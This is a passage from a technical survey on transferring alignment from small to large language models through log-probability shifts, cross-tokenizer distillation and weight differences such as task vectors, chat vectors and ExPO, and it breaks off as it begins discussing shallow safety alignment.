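Even if alignment taught only format, two models could shift by different amounts because they behaved differently before alignment. Suppose demonstrators use a step-by-step format 90% of the time, while the small model initially uses it 10% of the time and the large model 60%. If both models learn to match the demonstrators, the log-probability of choosing the format rises by 2.20 in the small model and by 0.41 in the large one. Applying the small model's shift to the large model at k = 1 would make it use the format 99% of the time, above the 90% target.

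For any response y, two models that learn the demonstrators' distribution exactly have shifts that differ by

Δ_small(x, y) − Δ_large(x, y) = log P₀(y|x) − log p₀(y|x)

The similarity of the shifts then depends on the similarity of the pretrained models, which can differ greatly. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compared 66 fine-tuned models with the models they came from and found a median divergence of 0.40 bits per byte of text. For random pairs of models of the same type, the median was 0.95. Two models of different sizes from one family, trained on similar data, may be closer than a random pair.

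Transfer could also succeed even if the superficial alignment hypothesis is false. If a small and a large model reach the optimum for the same reward with the same β, their shifts differ only by a constant for each prompt, so both shifts rank the responses to a prompt identically. This holds whether the reward is for politeness or for a correct proof. However, the argument requires training to reach the optimum, and it applies only to whole responses. The terms for single tokens can still differ between models, as the earlier algebra example showed.

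The mathematics gains that Feng and colleagues transferred appear to be a case of this kind, since the small models had learned to solve more problems, not just to write differently. But in Cui and colleagues' experiment, distillation from JustRL-1.5B, one of these small models, only made correct answers more frequent. If reinforcement learning had the same effect on JustRL-1.5B itself, its shift also reflects better use of existing ability. Direct-OPD's success would then be compatible with a broad version of the hypothesis, but not with the narrow version about style.

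WSPO's weak result with a pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version is harder to reconcile with the argument. The shift between those two models includes most of the change in format, so it should have transferred especially well. Proxy-tuning did work with such pairs, so the problem may be WSPO's training objective or its high strength.

A more decisive test would be to align a small and a large model on the same data, compute both shifts for the same set of responses, and count how often both shifts rank two responses to a prompt in the same order. None of these studies reports that figure.

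## Transfer across model families, tokenizers and base models

In most of the experiments so far, the small pair and the large model belonged to the same family. But a developer may have a well-aligned small model from one family and a large model from another. The two families may split text into different tokens, behave differently before alignment, and use different formats for chat and reasoning. Each of these differences can distort the shift.

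### One text, two tokenizers

A tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed list, its vocabulary. Even closely related models can have different tokenizers, as Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-2B do.

A difference in tokenizers hardly matters when scoring whole responses. The large model's output is text, so the small models' tokenizer can split it again for p₀ and p₁ to score. Both use the same tokens, so Δ is well defined. WSPO then compares Δ with the large model's own shift S, which is computed only from the large model's tokens, so it never compares the probabilities of individual tokens across the two tokenizers. If the loss divides each shift by the length of the response, it has to use the same length for both.

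Rewards for single tokens are harder to transfer between models with different tokenizers. *SimCT* (2026) describes two problems for on-policy distillation between such models. The models assign probabilities to different sets of tokens, and their tokens for the same text don't match one to one. Direct-OPD would face both problems because it scores individual tokens that the large model might write.

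Suppose the large model writes "12 notebooks". Its tokenizer produces four tokens: "1", "2", " note" and "books". The small models' tokenizer produces three:

| | "12" | " notebook" | "s" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before alignment, p₀ | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| After alignment, p₁ | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Log-ratio δ | 0.69 | −0.41 | 0.59 |

The shift for the whole text is 0.88, but there is no δ for "1" or for " note".

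### Scoring chunks of text

A common fix uses the token boundaries that both tokenizers share. *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation* (2026) groups the tokens between each pair of consecutive shared boundaries into a chunk. In the example, the shared boundaries are the start, the point after "12", and the end. This gives two chunks, "12" with a shift of 0.69 and " notebooks" with a shift of 0.18.

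These chunk scores are exact, but they still have to be divided among the large model's tokens. *CAST* (2026) starts by spreading the teacher's score for a chunk evenly over the tokens of the model in training. Here that would give "1" and "2" about 0.35 each, and " note" and "books" 0.09 each. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) also assigns credit to chunks before turning it into token rewards. A stricter rule keeps only chunks where one token matches one token, which would leave nothing to train on in this example.

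*Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (Minixhofer, Vulić and Ponti, 2025) trains directly on the probabilities of chunks. The method multiplies the token probabilities within each chunk, separately for teacher and student, and penalizes the difference between the two products. Because there are infinitely many possible chunks, it cannot compare the probabilities of all possible continuations, as ordinary distillation would. It considers only two outcomes, this chunk or anything else. If the teacher gives " notebooks" a probability of 0.18 and the student gives it 0.12, the loss compares (0.18, 0.82) with (0.12, 0.88).

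The method can also correct for what a token reveals about the text after it. If a vocabulary contains " World", the token " Worl" normally appears only when the next letter isn't "d". Two models that tokenize the same text differently can therefore condition on different information about what comes next. The correction multiplies a chunk's probability by the probability that a space or another boundary character follows. The shift Δ needs this correction less because p₀ and p₁ use the same tokens, so the bias cancels unless alignment changed how likely such a boundary is.

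Minixhofer and colleagues distilled an 8B Llama model specialized in mathematics into Gemma 2 2B. Averaged over two mathematics benchmarks, the student scored 52.6% with distillation, 51.7% with fine-tuning on the same data, and 53.3% with both. The standard errors were about 0.7 points, so distillation's advantage over fine-tuning is uncertain. They trained on fixed text and left on-policy training to future work.

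Their method can also move a model to a new tokenizer by distilling the original model into a copy that uses the new one. Moving Llama 3.2 3B to the Qwen2 tokenizer lowered its average on seven benchmarks from 59.3% to 58.6%. Gemma 2 2B fell from 58.0% to 55.1%. One could convert both small checkpoints to the large model's tokenizer, but each conversion would introduce its own errors, and Δ would include the difference between those errors.

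### Converting a model to bytes

All the tokenizers discussed here represent a given text as the same sequence of bytes, so any two models that predict the next byte can work together. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how to convert existing models into next-byte predictors without retraining them.

Simply tokenizing the text so far and predicting the next token fails when the text ends in the middle of a word. OLMo2-1B gives "ld" a probability of about 0.0005 after "Hello wor", even though it gives " world" a probability of 0.03 after "Hello". The tokenizer never splits "world" into "wor" and "ld", so the model has learned not to continue that way.

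Hayase and colleagues instead list all the valid token sequences that cover the text so far, allowing the last token to extend beyond it, and add up the probabilities of the sequences that have the same next byte. The list stays short because only the tokenization near the end of the text is uncertain. On English text, the converted model needed 0.87 bits per character, compared with 0.85 for the original model and 6.94 for the obvious approach. Generation is slower because the converted model predicts one byte at a time, while an average token in their sample covers about 4.5 characters.

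The same kind of sum gives a δ for each of the large model's tokens. In the example, suppose the only other likely small-model token that starts with " note" is " notepad", with a probability of 0.1 before alignment and 0.4 after it. The probability that the text continues with " note" then rises from 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 to 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, a log-ratio of 0.41. The rest of the chunk's score, −0.22, is the δ for "books". Alignment made a word starting with "note" more likely, but made it less likely that this word would be "notebooks". Splitting the score evenly would have given both tokens 0.09, rewarding "books" even though its own δ is negative.

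*Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) calculates such probabilities for tokenizers built by byte-pair encoding, the usual method, which merges frequent pairs of symbols. If the model's vocabulary contains every token in the other, the result is exact and takes a constant number of model evaluations per token. Otherwise, the choice is between a slower exact method and a faster approximation. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) points out that one can also convert models' predictions to the largest set of tokens they all share, which would make generation faster than converting them to bytes.

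### Mapping one vocabulary to another

Direct-OPD scores 16 candidate tokens at every position, and the large model writes at most one of them, so it needs probabilities for the alternatives as well as for the finished text. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem for ordinary distillation between models with different tokenizers. Its method assigns each teacher token's probability to the longest student token that it starts with. If " note" is the longest student token that begins both " notebook" and " notepad", the probabilities of both go to " note". Any probability without a match goes into a separate category, so none is lost. Applying this mapping to p₀ and p₁ before taking the log-ratio would again give " note" a δ of 0.41.

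Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B with three teachers whose tokenizers differed increasingly from its own. The table gives average accuracy in percent on six mathematics and coding benchmarks. The student averaged 24.7% before training.

| Teacher | Overlap with the student's tokenization | SimCT | Byte-prefix mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.92 | 35.3 | 39.0 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 0.87 | 26.3 | 41.5 |
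| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.81 | 25.0 | 38.7 |

SimCT trains only on pieces of text that both tokenizers can express, and it lost almost all of its benefit with the two less similar tokenizers. The teachers also differ in ability, so the decline may have other causes, but the byte-prefix mapping did well with all three teachers.

Exact matching can also harm code, where spaces at the start of a line have meaning, because tokenizers group those spaces differently. With one teacher, the student learned the teacher's way of splitting spaces instead of the right indentation, and the share of its programs that passed their tests fell from 49% to 9%. Ignoring positions that contain only spaces or tabs prevented this drop. A reward based on Δ might suffer less from this problem, since p₀ and p₁ group spaces in the same way, but these experiments matched a teacher's full distribution rather than a shift.

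### Different starting points

The small pair and the large model may behave differently before alignment even if they share a tokenizer. *Proxy OPD* (2026) isolates this difference as log p₀ − log P₀, the part of the ordinary distillation reward that depends only on the two starting models. Weak-to-strong methods remove this term from the reward.

*CompassOPD* (2026) compared the updates that different Qwen3.5 teachers would make to the same student-written text. The 0.8B and 35B teachers agreed on whether to raise or lower a token's probability at about 70% of positions. The 0.8B model is much less capable, so some of this agreement probably reflects the family's shared tendencies rather than skill. The paper therefore proposes distilling into another family using likelihood shifts within the teacher's family.

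Δ still depends on p₀ even after the difference between the starting models is removed. The large model may already do what alignment taught the small one, as in the earlier example where adding the shift raised its use of a step-by-step format to 99%. It may also write text that neither small model would produce. If p₀ gives a phrase a probability of one in a million and p₁ gives it three in a million, the shift is 1.1. That is larger than the shift of 0.69 for a token whose probability doubled from 0.2 to 0.4, but the phrase's shift may be mostly noise because it is the log ratio of two tiny estimates. At a strength of 10, training would push the model to make the phrase about 60,000 times as likely.

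### Value differences between Llama and Gemma

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined log-ratios between models from different families. They first had ten leading open reward models, built on Llama or Gemma, score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships, such as "love", lower. The same pattern appeared in the word probabilities of the underlying language models, both pretrained and instruction-tuned.

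They then treated the log-ratio between an instruction-tuned Gemma model and an instruction-tuned Llama model as an implicit reward. The raw log-ratio gave extreme scores to tokens that neither model would ever use as an answer. They therefore weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

where p is Gemma's probability for the token and q is Llama's. This weight would reduce the score of the one-in-a-million phrase above to about 0.000002, while the token that went from 0.2 to 0.4 would score 0.21. To test the measure, they fine-tuned a Gemma model to favour ten words about authority, and found that it recovered those words better than the alternatives they tried.

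For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest score among more than 85,000 tokens. "Love" had the second lowest, above only a marker for bold text. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 combinations of Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with model size. The score is a log-ratio, which is formally a reward, but no one trained either model to prefer freedom to love or the reverse. Researchers should therefore compare a small aligned model with its own starting checkpoint, not with a model from another family.

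The weighting would not be a simple fix for weak-to-strong training. It suppresses the reward on tokens to which both small models assign low probability, but the large model may write such tokens often, and some may be good. Training would then neither encourage nor discourage them, and its target would no longer be P*.

Christian and colleagues also trained new reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preferences and settings. With about 77,000 preferences, the difference in values narrowed early in training but didn't disappear. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 preferences or more, and reward models built on Qwen still differed from the other two after training on that many.

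Training on the same data led the Gemma-based model to rank achievement words higher and relationship words lower, and the Llama-based model to do the opposite, because the two started with opposite preferences. If a small language model's Δ behaved this way, a Gemma pair would favour achievement words, and its shift would push a Llama model further in the direction it already leaned. The experiment doesn't show that Δ behaves this way, because it used explicit reward models. Wu and colleagues found that fine-tuning shifted Llama and Mistral models in similar ways, which suggests that Δ doesn't always behave as the reward models did.

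### Training a reward for reuse

Instead of recovering a reward from two finished checkpoints, one can train it for use with other models from the start. In *Portable Reward Tuning*, a team at NTT, a Japanese telecommunications company, trained a network r so that the combined model

p₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)) / Z(x)

predicts the fine-tuning examples as well as possible. Here y is the next token, and p₀ stays frozen. The loss is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning, but the training changes r instead of p₀. Afterwards, one can replace p₀ with another pretrained model that has the same vocabulary.

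This requires running two models during generation, whereas emulated fine-tuning requires three. With a Llama 2 7B reward and a 13B base model, generation took 27.8 milliseconds per token, compared with 39.8 for emulated fine-tuning and 26.0 for the base model alone. Accuracy was similar to that of emulated fine-tuning.

The team also proved a limit on how much the combined model can change when the base model is replaced. If the divergence between the old and new base models is at most a small number ε, the divergence between the two combined models is at most proportional to √ε. The constant in this bound depends on the largest value of exp(r) relative to its average. For the implicit reward Δ, exp(Δ) is the ratio p₁/p₀, and its average under p₀ is exactly 1 because the probabilities in p₁ sum to 1. The constant therefore depends on the largest ratio. A token that alignment raised from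 0.001 to 0.9 has a ratio of 900, so the guarantee is weak where alignment raised a token's probability the most. It is also weak for base models that are far apart.

In the language experiments, the base models came from the same family as the reward or from a close successor. For example, a reward trained with Qwen2-0.5B was used on Qwen2.5 models. Image classifiers only need to share a list of labels, so the image experiments could change the architecture more, and rewards trained with one kind of vision network also worked with another.

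The method failed for code in the Falcon 3 family. The 7B and 10B models trained on a reward from the 1B model scored lower on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, than their pretrained versions. Instruction tuning had barely improved the 1B model's own coding, so the team concluded that the reward contained no useful information about code and acted as noise. A shared vocabulary and model family therefore don't guarantee transfer if the small model didn't improve at the task.

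### Chat format and reasoning style

Each family of chat models has its own format, with special tokens marking where each turn begins and ends. Wang and colleagues therefore put every response into the teacher's format before the teacher scored it. Similarly, a small pair would need responses in the small family's format for both p₀ and p₁. If p₀ is a pretrained model that has never seen this format, part of Δ may come from p₁ having learned the format rather than having learned to answer well.

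The token that ends a response needs separate handling because it contains no text to match. Suppose alignment raised the small model's probability of stopping after a complete answer from 0.05 to 0.8. This adds 2.8 to Δ, more than three times the shift for "12 notebooks". If the conversion between tokenizers drops this term, the large model receives no reward for stopping at the right time. Wang and colleagues map all the teacher's stop tokens to the student's stop token. With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, this helped reduce the share of competition problems on which the student reached the length limit from 97% to 34%. With other methods, the share was between 49% and 62%.

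Reasoning models also use a marker to end their reasoning before they answer. In one case, it was a single token for the student but three tokens for the teacher. A simple mapping would have given the marker almost no probability and taught the student never to finish reasoning. Wang and colleagues correct this by multiplying the teacher's probabilities for the three tokens.

Even when the markers match, a small pair that answers briefly may give unreliable scores to thousands of tokens of trial, error and checking, because such text is unlike its own responses. Feng and colleagues suspected that scores became unreliable late in long responses, even though both their small and large models were reasoning models.

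### Tests across families

Hayase and colleagues provide the clearest test of a small model pair whose tokenizer differs from the large model's. They applied proxy-tuning byte by byte, using OLMo2-1B before and after alignment to steer the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives scores in percent.

| | Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | OLMo2-1B, aligned | Llama 3.1 8B, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
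| GSM8K, accuracy | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU, multiple-choice accuracy | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

On GSM8K and MMLU, the steered model did much better than either model alone, so the shift helped the larger model use abilities that the small one lacked. On AlpacaEval 2, it only matched the small aligned model. The pretrained model's MMLU score was close to the 25% expected from guessing, probably because its prompt contained no examples, so part of the MMLU gain may come from answering in the expected format. The comparison doesn't include a directly aligned Llama 3.1 8B, so it doesn't show how much of the possible improvement the shift achieved.

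Weak-to-strong search also works when the large model and the small pair have different vocabularies, because the small pair only has to score finished pieces of text. There is less evidence that training works across such differences. Zhu and colleagues did not study transfer across architectures with WSPO. Feng and colleagues improved Qwen3 models with a pair from the R1-Distill family, but the small R1-Distill models descend from earlier Qwen models. Wang and colleagues trained across real tokenizer differences, but with teachers much stronger than the student and without subtracting p₀. None of these groups trained a large model on the shift of a weaker pair with a substantially different tokenizer.

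## Transferring alignment as a difference of weights

The methods so far compare the outputs of two checkpoints. If another model has the same architecture, there is a simpler option, which is to copy the change in the parameters themselves. With θ₀ and θ₁ for the parameters, or weights, of a model before and after alignment, the weight difference is

D = θ₁ − θ₀

Adding the weight difference D to another model with weights θ′₀ gives θ′₀ + s · D, where the scale s is usually 1. Computing and adding D takes one subtraction and one addition per parameter, and needs no training, prompts or responses.

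Some papers write the weight difference as Δ. Here, D is the weight difference, a fixed list of numbers with one for each parameter, and Δ is the log-probability shift, a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. D can be added only to a model with the same list of parameters, whereas Δ can score text from any model.

### How a weight difference changes log-probabilities

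If D is small, calculus links the two. Let g(x, y) be the gradient of log p₀(y|x), which lists how fast the log-probability changes as each parameter increases. Then

Δ(x, y) ≈ g(x, y) · D

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. This is a first-order approximation, so it treats the log-probability as a straight line near θ₀.

Suppose a model with two parameters, a and b, answers "yes" or "no" and sets log p(yes) − log p(no) to a · b. It starts at a = 1 and b = 2, so the value is 2. Alignment adds 0.1 to each parameter, which raises the value to 1.1 · 2.1 = 2.31. The shift Δ is therefore 0.31 higher for "yes" than for "no". The gradient at the start is (2, 1), so the approximation predicts 0.30. With ten times the weight difference, the value rises by 4, to 2 · 3 = 6, while the approximation predicts a rise of 3.

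A second model with a = −1 and b = −2 gives exactly the same answers as the first, because the two minus signs cancel. But adding the same D gives (−0.9) · (−1.9) = 1.71, so "yes" becomes less likely rather than more likely. The gradient at this starting point is (−2, −1), the opposite of the first model's. A weight difference therefore has a predictable effect only on models whose gradients resemble those at θ₀, which in practice means models with nearly the same weights. The first model's Δ would still favour "yes" in the second model, because it depends only on the text.

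### Task arithmetic and chat vectors

In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced weight differences, which they called task vectors, as a general tool. They fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model on different tasks, then added or subtracted the resulting vectors, using held-out data to choose the scale.

Adding the vectors of two image-classification tasks gave a single model that kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialized models. With all eight tasks, the best model kept 91.2%. Subtracting a task's vector from the largest image model lowered average accuracy on the target tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, but accuracy on ImageNet, an unrelated test, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Subtracting a random vector of the same size lowered target accuracy only to 60.9%, so the vector's direction mattered. Fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on toxic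 comments and subtracting the resulting vector from the original model reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little loss of fluency.

These experiments applied each vector to the checkpoint it came from or to other fine-tuned copies of that checkpoint. A later theoretical analysis, *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025), also defines its merged models in terms of one shared pretrained model.

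In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, then added the weight difference between the English Llama 2 chat model and its original pretrained version. GPT-4 scored the answers to 80 translated questions, each out of 10.

| Training after Llama 2 13B | Score |
|---|---|
| Chinese pretraining, then fine-tuning on about 80,000 examples | 6.13 |
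| Chinese pretraining, then chat vector | 7.03 |
| Chinese pretraining, fine-tuning and chat vector | 7.37 |
| Official chat training, Chinese pretraining and fine-tuning | 6.46 |

The last row combines nearly the same components as the third in a different order. Its lower score suggests that the Chinese training erased some of the chat ability, and that adding the vector afterwards avoids this loss. The vector also transferred the effects of safety training. On prompts inviting insults, the fine-tuned model gave unsafe answers 66.0% of the time without the vector and 7.5% with it.

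The vector also transferred unwanted behavior. When Huang and colleagues added it to Chinese-LLaMA 13B, another Chinese version of Llama, only 20.9% of the model's answers to safety prompts were in Chinese, and most of the rest were in English. Halving the scale made the model answer in Chinese again, but the score fell from 7.07 to 4.61 and unsafe answers to insult prompts rose from 2.5% to 47.5%. If the model had already been fine-tuned in Chinese, half the vector worked well on every measure. The right scale therefore depends on what the receiving model can already do, and the same is true of the right strength k for Δ.

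### Extrapolating along the weight difference

A model can also receive more of its own weight difference. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, call this ExPO and compute

θ₂ = θ₁ + α(θ₁ − θ₀) = θ₀ + (1 + α) · D

Here θ₀ is the model after supervised fine-tuning and θ₁ the model after preference training. The same first-order reasoning applies: if moving from θ₀ to θ₁ improved the model and the step was small, moving a little further in the same direction should improve it more. Preference training does take small steps. In Zephyr 7B, DPO changed the weights about 28 times less than supervised fine-tuning did.

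The scale 1 + α plays the same role as a strength k above 1 because, by the approximation above, multiplying D by 1 + α multiplies every log-probability shift by about the same factor. The results of the two kinds of extrapolation differ more as the step grows. In the example with two parameters, ten times the weight difference gave a value of 6, while k = 10 would give 2 + 10 · 0.31 = 5.1. Extrapolating probabilities always gives a valid target that ranks changes by Δ, but extrapolating weights also alters the network's internal computation in ways that Δ doesn't describe. If the weights move far enough, the network stops producing sensible text.

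Zheng and colleagues stopped the DPO training of Zephyr 7B at different points and used a reward model to search for the best α. The table gives length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2. The model scored 8.7% before DPO.

| Share of DPO steps | After DPO | After ExPO | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.4 | 16.3 | 8.0 |
| 20% | 12.9 | 21.3 | 2.5 |
| 40% | 14.6 | 16.6 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 17.3 | 20.2 | 0.3 |

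Extrapolation produced a better model with a fifth of the training than the full run did. It took about 3 GPU-hours instead of 12, including the search for α. Above the best α, quality dropped sharply, and the models wrote gibberish or failed to stop. This happened at a smaller α in models that had received more training, which is consistent with the approximation holding only near θ₀.

The 20% model also beat the fully trained one when both were extrapolated. Zheng and colleagues suspect that later training picks up accidental features of the data, such as a preference for long answers. To test this, they trained first on the pairs where the preferred response was longest relative to the other. At 10% of the steps, ExPO then raised the reward-model score only from 4.62 to 4.69, compared with 3.59 to 5.82 for randomly chosen pairs. At 40%, ExPO no longer helped. This is direct evidence that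 extrapolation amplifies whatever training taught besides the intended reward. Even in the successful 20% model, extrapolation nearly doubled the average response length, from 294 to 567 tokens.

Given this result, an early checkpoint in the small pair, used with a high strength, might give a better reward than a fully trained one. Feng and colleagues found that an early checkpoint gave a weaker shift in Direct-OPD, but they never used a strength above 2.

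The gains were smaller for models that other developers had already finished. ExPO added 0.3 to 4.5 points to the length-controlled win rate across twelve such models, which had 1.8 to 70 billion parameters. It usually also amplified the side effects of alignment. For instance, where DPO had lowered a model's accuracy on school mathematics, ExPO lowered it further.

Extrapolating from a pretrained model through its fine-tuned version usually brought no improvement and sometimes made the model collapse. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the much larger change in weights. WSPO, which extrapolates log-probabilities instead of weights, also gained little from such a pair. In both cases, strong extrapolation seems to work better on the small, late change from preference training than on the change from all of post-training.

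### Moving post-training to an updated base model

In *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025) proposed adding the weight changes from an earlier version's post-training to each new version of a pretrained model, instead of repeating post-training. The two versions must have the same number of layers and attention heads, the same dimensions and the same tokenizer. They took the difference between the weights of Llama 3 Instruct and pretrained Llama 3 and added it to pretrained Llama 3.1. At 70 billion parameters, the resulting model reached about 95% of the average performance of Llama 3.1 Instruct, which had received its own post-training.

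That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because anyone who has the old weight difference also has the old Instruct model. The table shows the average score, in percent, across the twelve benchmarks that Cao and colleagues report.

| Size | Llama 3 Instruct | Llama 3.1 with the old difference | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 58.9 | 59.9 | 66.3 |
| 70B | 76.2 | 75.9 | 80.1 |

The transferred models were about as good as the old Instruct models. The two pretrained versions had similar scores on many of these benchmarks, so there wasn't much to gain from the update.

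In a second experiment, Cao and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 3.1 on a document about an unfamiliar subject, then added the difference in weights between Llama 3.1 Instruct and its pretrained version. Both the 8B and the 70B model correctly answered 76.7% of 60 questions about the document, while the ordinary Instruct models answered none. Here the weight difference did save a round of post-training. The 70B model kept most of its general abilities, but the 8B model lost more, falling from 67.9% to 56.5% on a test of using software tools.

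Performance changed gradually as the scale of the weight difference varied from 0.5 to 1.5, and mostly peaked near 1. ExPO had improved performance with scales above 1 when the difference came from preference training. But the difference here covers all of post-training, and extrapolation had not helped ExPO in that case either.

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, also moved differences from newer model versions to older ones. The Llama 3.0 8B base scored 44.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, when the post-training difference from Llama 3.1 was added to its weights. Llama 3.0 Instruct scored 28.8% and Llama 3.1 Instruct 50.3%, so most of the advantage of the newer post-training carried over to the older base. Llama 3.1 Instruct is still the better choice for someone who wants the best chat model, but the transfer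 may be useful when the older base has been adapted to a particular use.

Tests in other languages show a more practical benefit. Fine-tuning Llama 3.0 8B Instruct on Turkish raised its accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test from 30.8% to 43.2%. Adding the resulting change in weights to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct raised its accuracy from 27.7% to the same 43.2%, without further training. In Sinhala, Llama 3.1 Instruct was already better than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0, and the transfer brought no gain.

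### How close the two models have to be

To find out when such transfers work, Lin and colleagues used five checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B. The first three came from a long stage on general web text, and the last two from a short second stage with more scientific and mathematical text. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same 220,000 mathematics examples and added the resulting weight difference to each of the other four. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in percent, with the receiving checkpoints in the columns.

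| Weight difference from | Stage 1, step 300K | Stage 1, step 600K | Stage 1, step 929K | Stage 2, step 6K | Stage 2, step 12K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Stage 1, step 300K | – | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| Stage 1, step 600K | 19.0 | – | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| Stage 1, step 929K | 14.3 | 25.0 | – | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| Stage 2, step 6K | 11.8 | 18.0 | 22.6 | – | 77.1 |
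| Stage 2, step 12K | 11.9 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 72.9 | – |
| Direct fine-tuning | 45.1 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

Transfer between the last two checkpoints worked about as well as direct fine-tuning, but the weight difference from the earliest checkpoint lowered the last checkpoint's accuracy from 65.5% to 19.6%. Sharing an architecture, a tokenizer and even a pretraining run is therefore not enough for transfer to work. Lin and colleagues conclude that the two models should be linearly connected, meaning that models on the straight line between their weights also perform well.

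Adding the weight difference from the end of stage 1 raised the next checkpoint's accuracy from 64.5% to 68.6%, but the reverse transfer lowered accuracy from 24.4% to 22.6%. The distance between two checkpoints is the same in both directions, so closeness alone doesn't explain these results. Lin and colleagues infer that the receiving model also has to be capable enough to use the change.

### Why a small model's weight difference doesn't fit a large model

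Adding the weight difference isn't defined between models of different sizes. If a layer in the small model turns 2,000 numbers into 2,000 others, its weights form a table of 4 million entries. The corresponding layer in a model twice as wide has 16 million. The larger model may also have more layers, in which case it isn't clear which layers correspond.

Filling the missing entries with zeros wouldn't help, because the coordinates don't match. The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary, since reordering them along with their connected weights doesn't change the model's output. A fine-tuned model keeps the order of the model it started from, but the hundredth unit of one network has no particular relation to the hundredth unit of another that was pretrained separately. The two-parameter models above had this problem even though they were the same size and gave the same answers.

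One way around it is to translate between the coordinates. Researchers can feed the same inputs to both models, record the activations (the numbers that pass between layers), and look for a linear map that turns one model's activations into the other's. For a single layer, a natural construction is

D_large = R_out · D_small · R_in

where R_in translates the large layer's inputs into the small model's coordinates, and R_out translates the resulting change back. The shapes now fit. But if the small layer is 2,000 units wide and the large one 4,000, this update ignores at least half of the directions in the large layer's input.

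There is some evidence that suitable maps exist. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted such maps, with a constant offset, between small and large language models. They used the maps to transfer sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations down into interpretable features. Starting from a transferred autoencoder reduced the compute needed to train one for the larger model by up to 50%. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) used similar maps to transfer steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to produce a certain behaviour. Their findings suggest that a steering vector from a small model can still guide a larger one after translation. A full weight difference is harder to move because it changes many layers at once and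 errors in one layer affect the inputs of the next.

Other researchers have tried to translate the weight differences themselves. *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment* (2025) did so between image models with different pretraining, using rotations that preserve the size of the update. Transferring only selected attention weights or small added LoRA matrices worked better than transferring all parameters. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) extends the idea to models of different widths. Its method, Theseus, computes an update meant to change the receiving model's activations as the original update changed the source model's. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on vision and language tasks. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) pursues the same goal layer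 by layer.

Beating other transfer methods is a weaker result than matching direct training of the large model or training it on Δ. Translated weight differences remain less established than the log-probability shift for transferring a whole course of alignment to a larger language model.

### Choosing between weights and log-probabilities

A weight difference is the better choice when someone has already aligned a close relative of the same size, such as the previous version of a base model or the version before it was trained on a new language. Trying it takes almost no compute, and the resulting model runs at normal speed without any other model. It also avoids a weakness of Δ, since no small model has to score unfamiliar text. But the addition has no target or penalty to keep the change from going too far, so the developer has to test the result and adjust the scale.

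ExPO may further improve a large model with little compute if the model has already had some preference training of its own, provided that the training was short and its data didn't favour longer responses. It can't transfer anything from a smaller model.

When only a small model has been aligned, the log-probability shift is more practical because it doesn't depend on the shape of the network.

The two forms could also be combined when a developer releases new small and large models at the same time. Adding the old weight difference to the new small model would produce an aligned version without training. The new small model and its aligned version could then supply Δ for the new large model, though any error in the first transfer would become part of the reward in the second.

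## What happens when the small model's alignment is shallow

Even if the shift transfers perfectly, the large model can learn only what alignment changed in the small one, and safety training may change little beyond the first words of a response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) calls safety alignment shallow if it mainly changes a model's probabilities over the first few tokens, enough to produce a basic refusal. A model with deep alignment can return to refusing even after its response has begun badly. Shallowness here refers to where in the response the change occurs, which makes it different from the superficial alignment hypothesis, a claim about what kind of change alignment makes.

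### Where safety training changes a response

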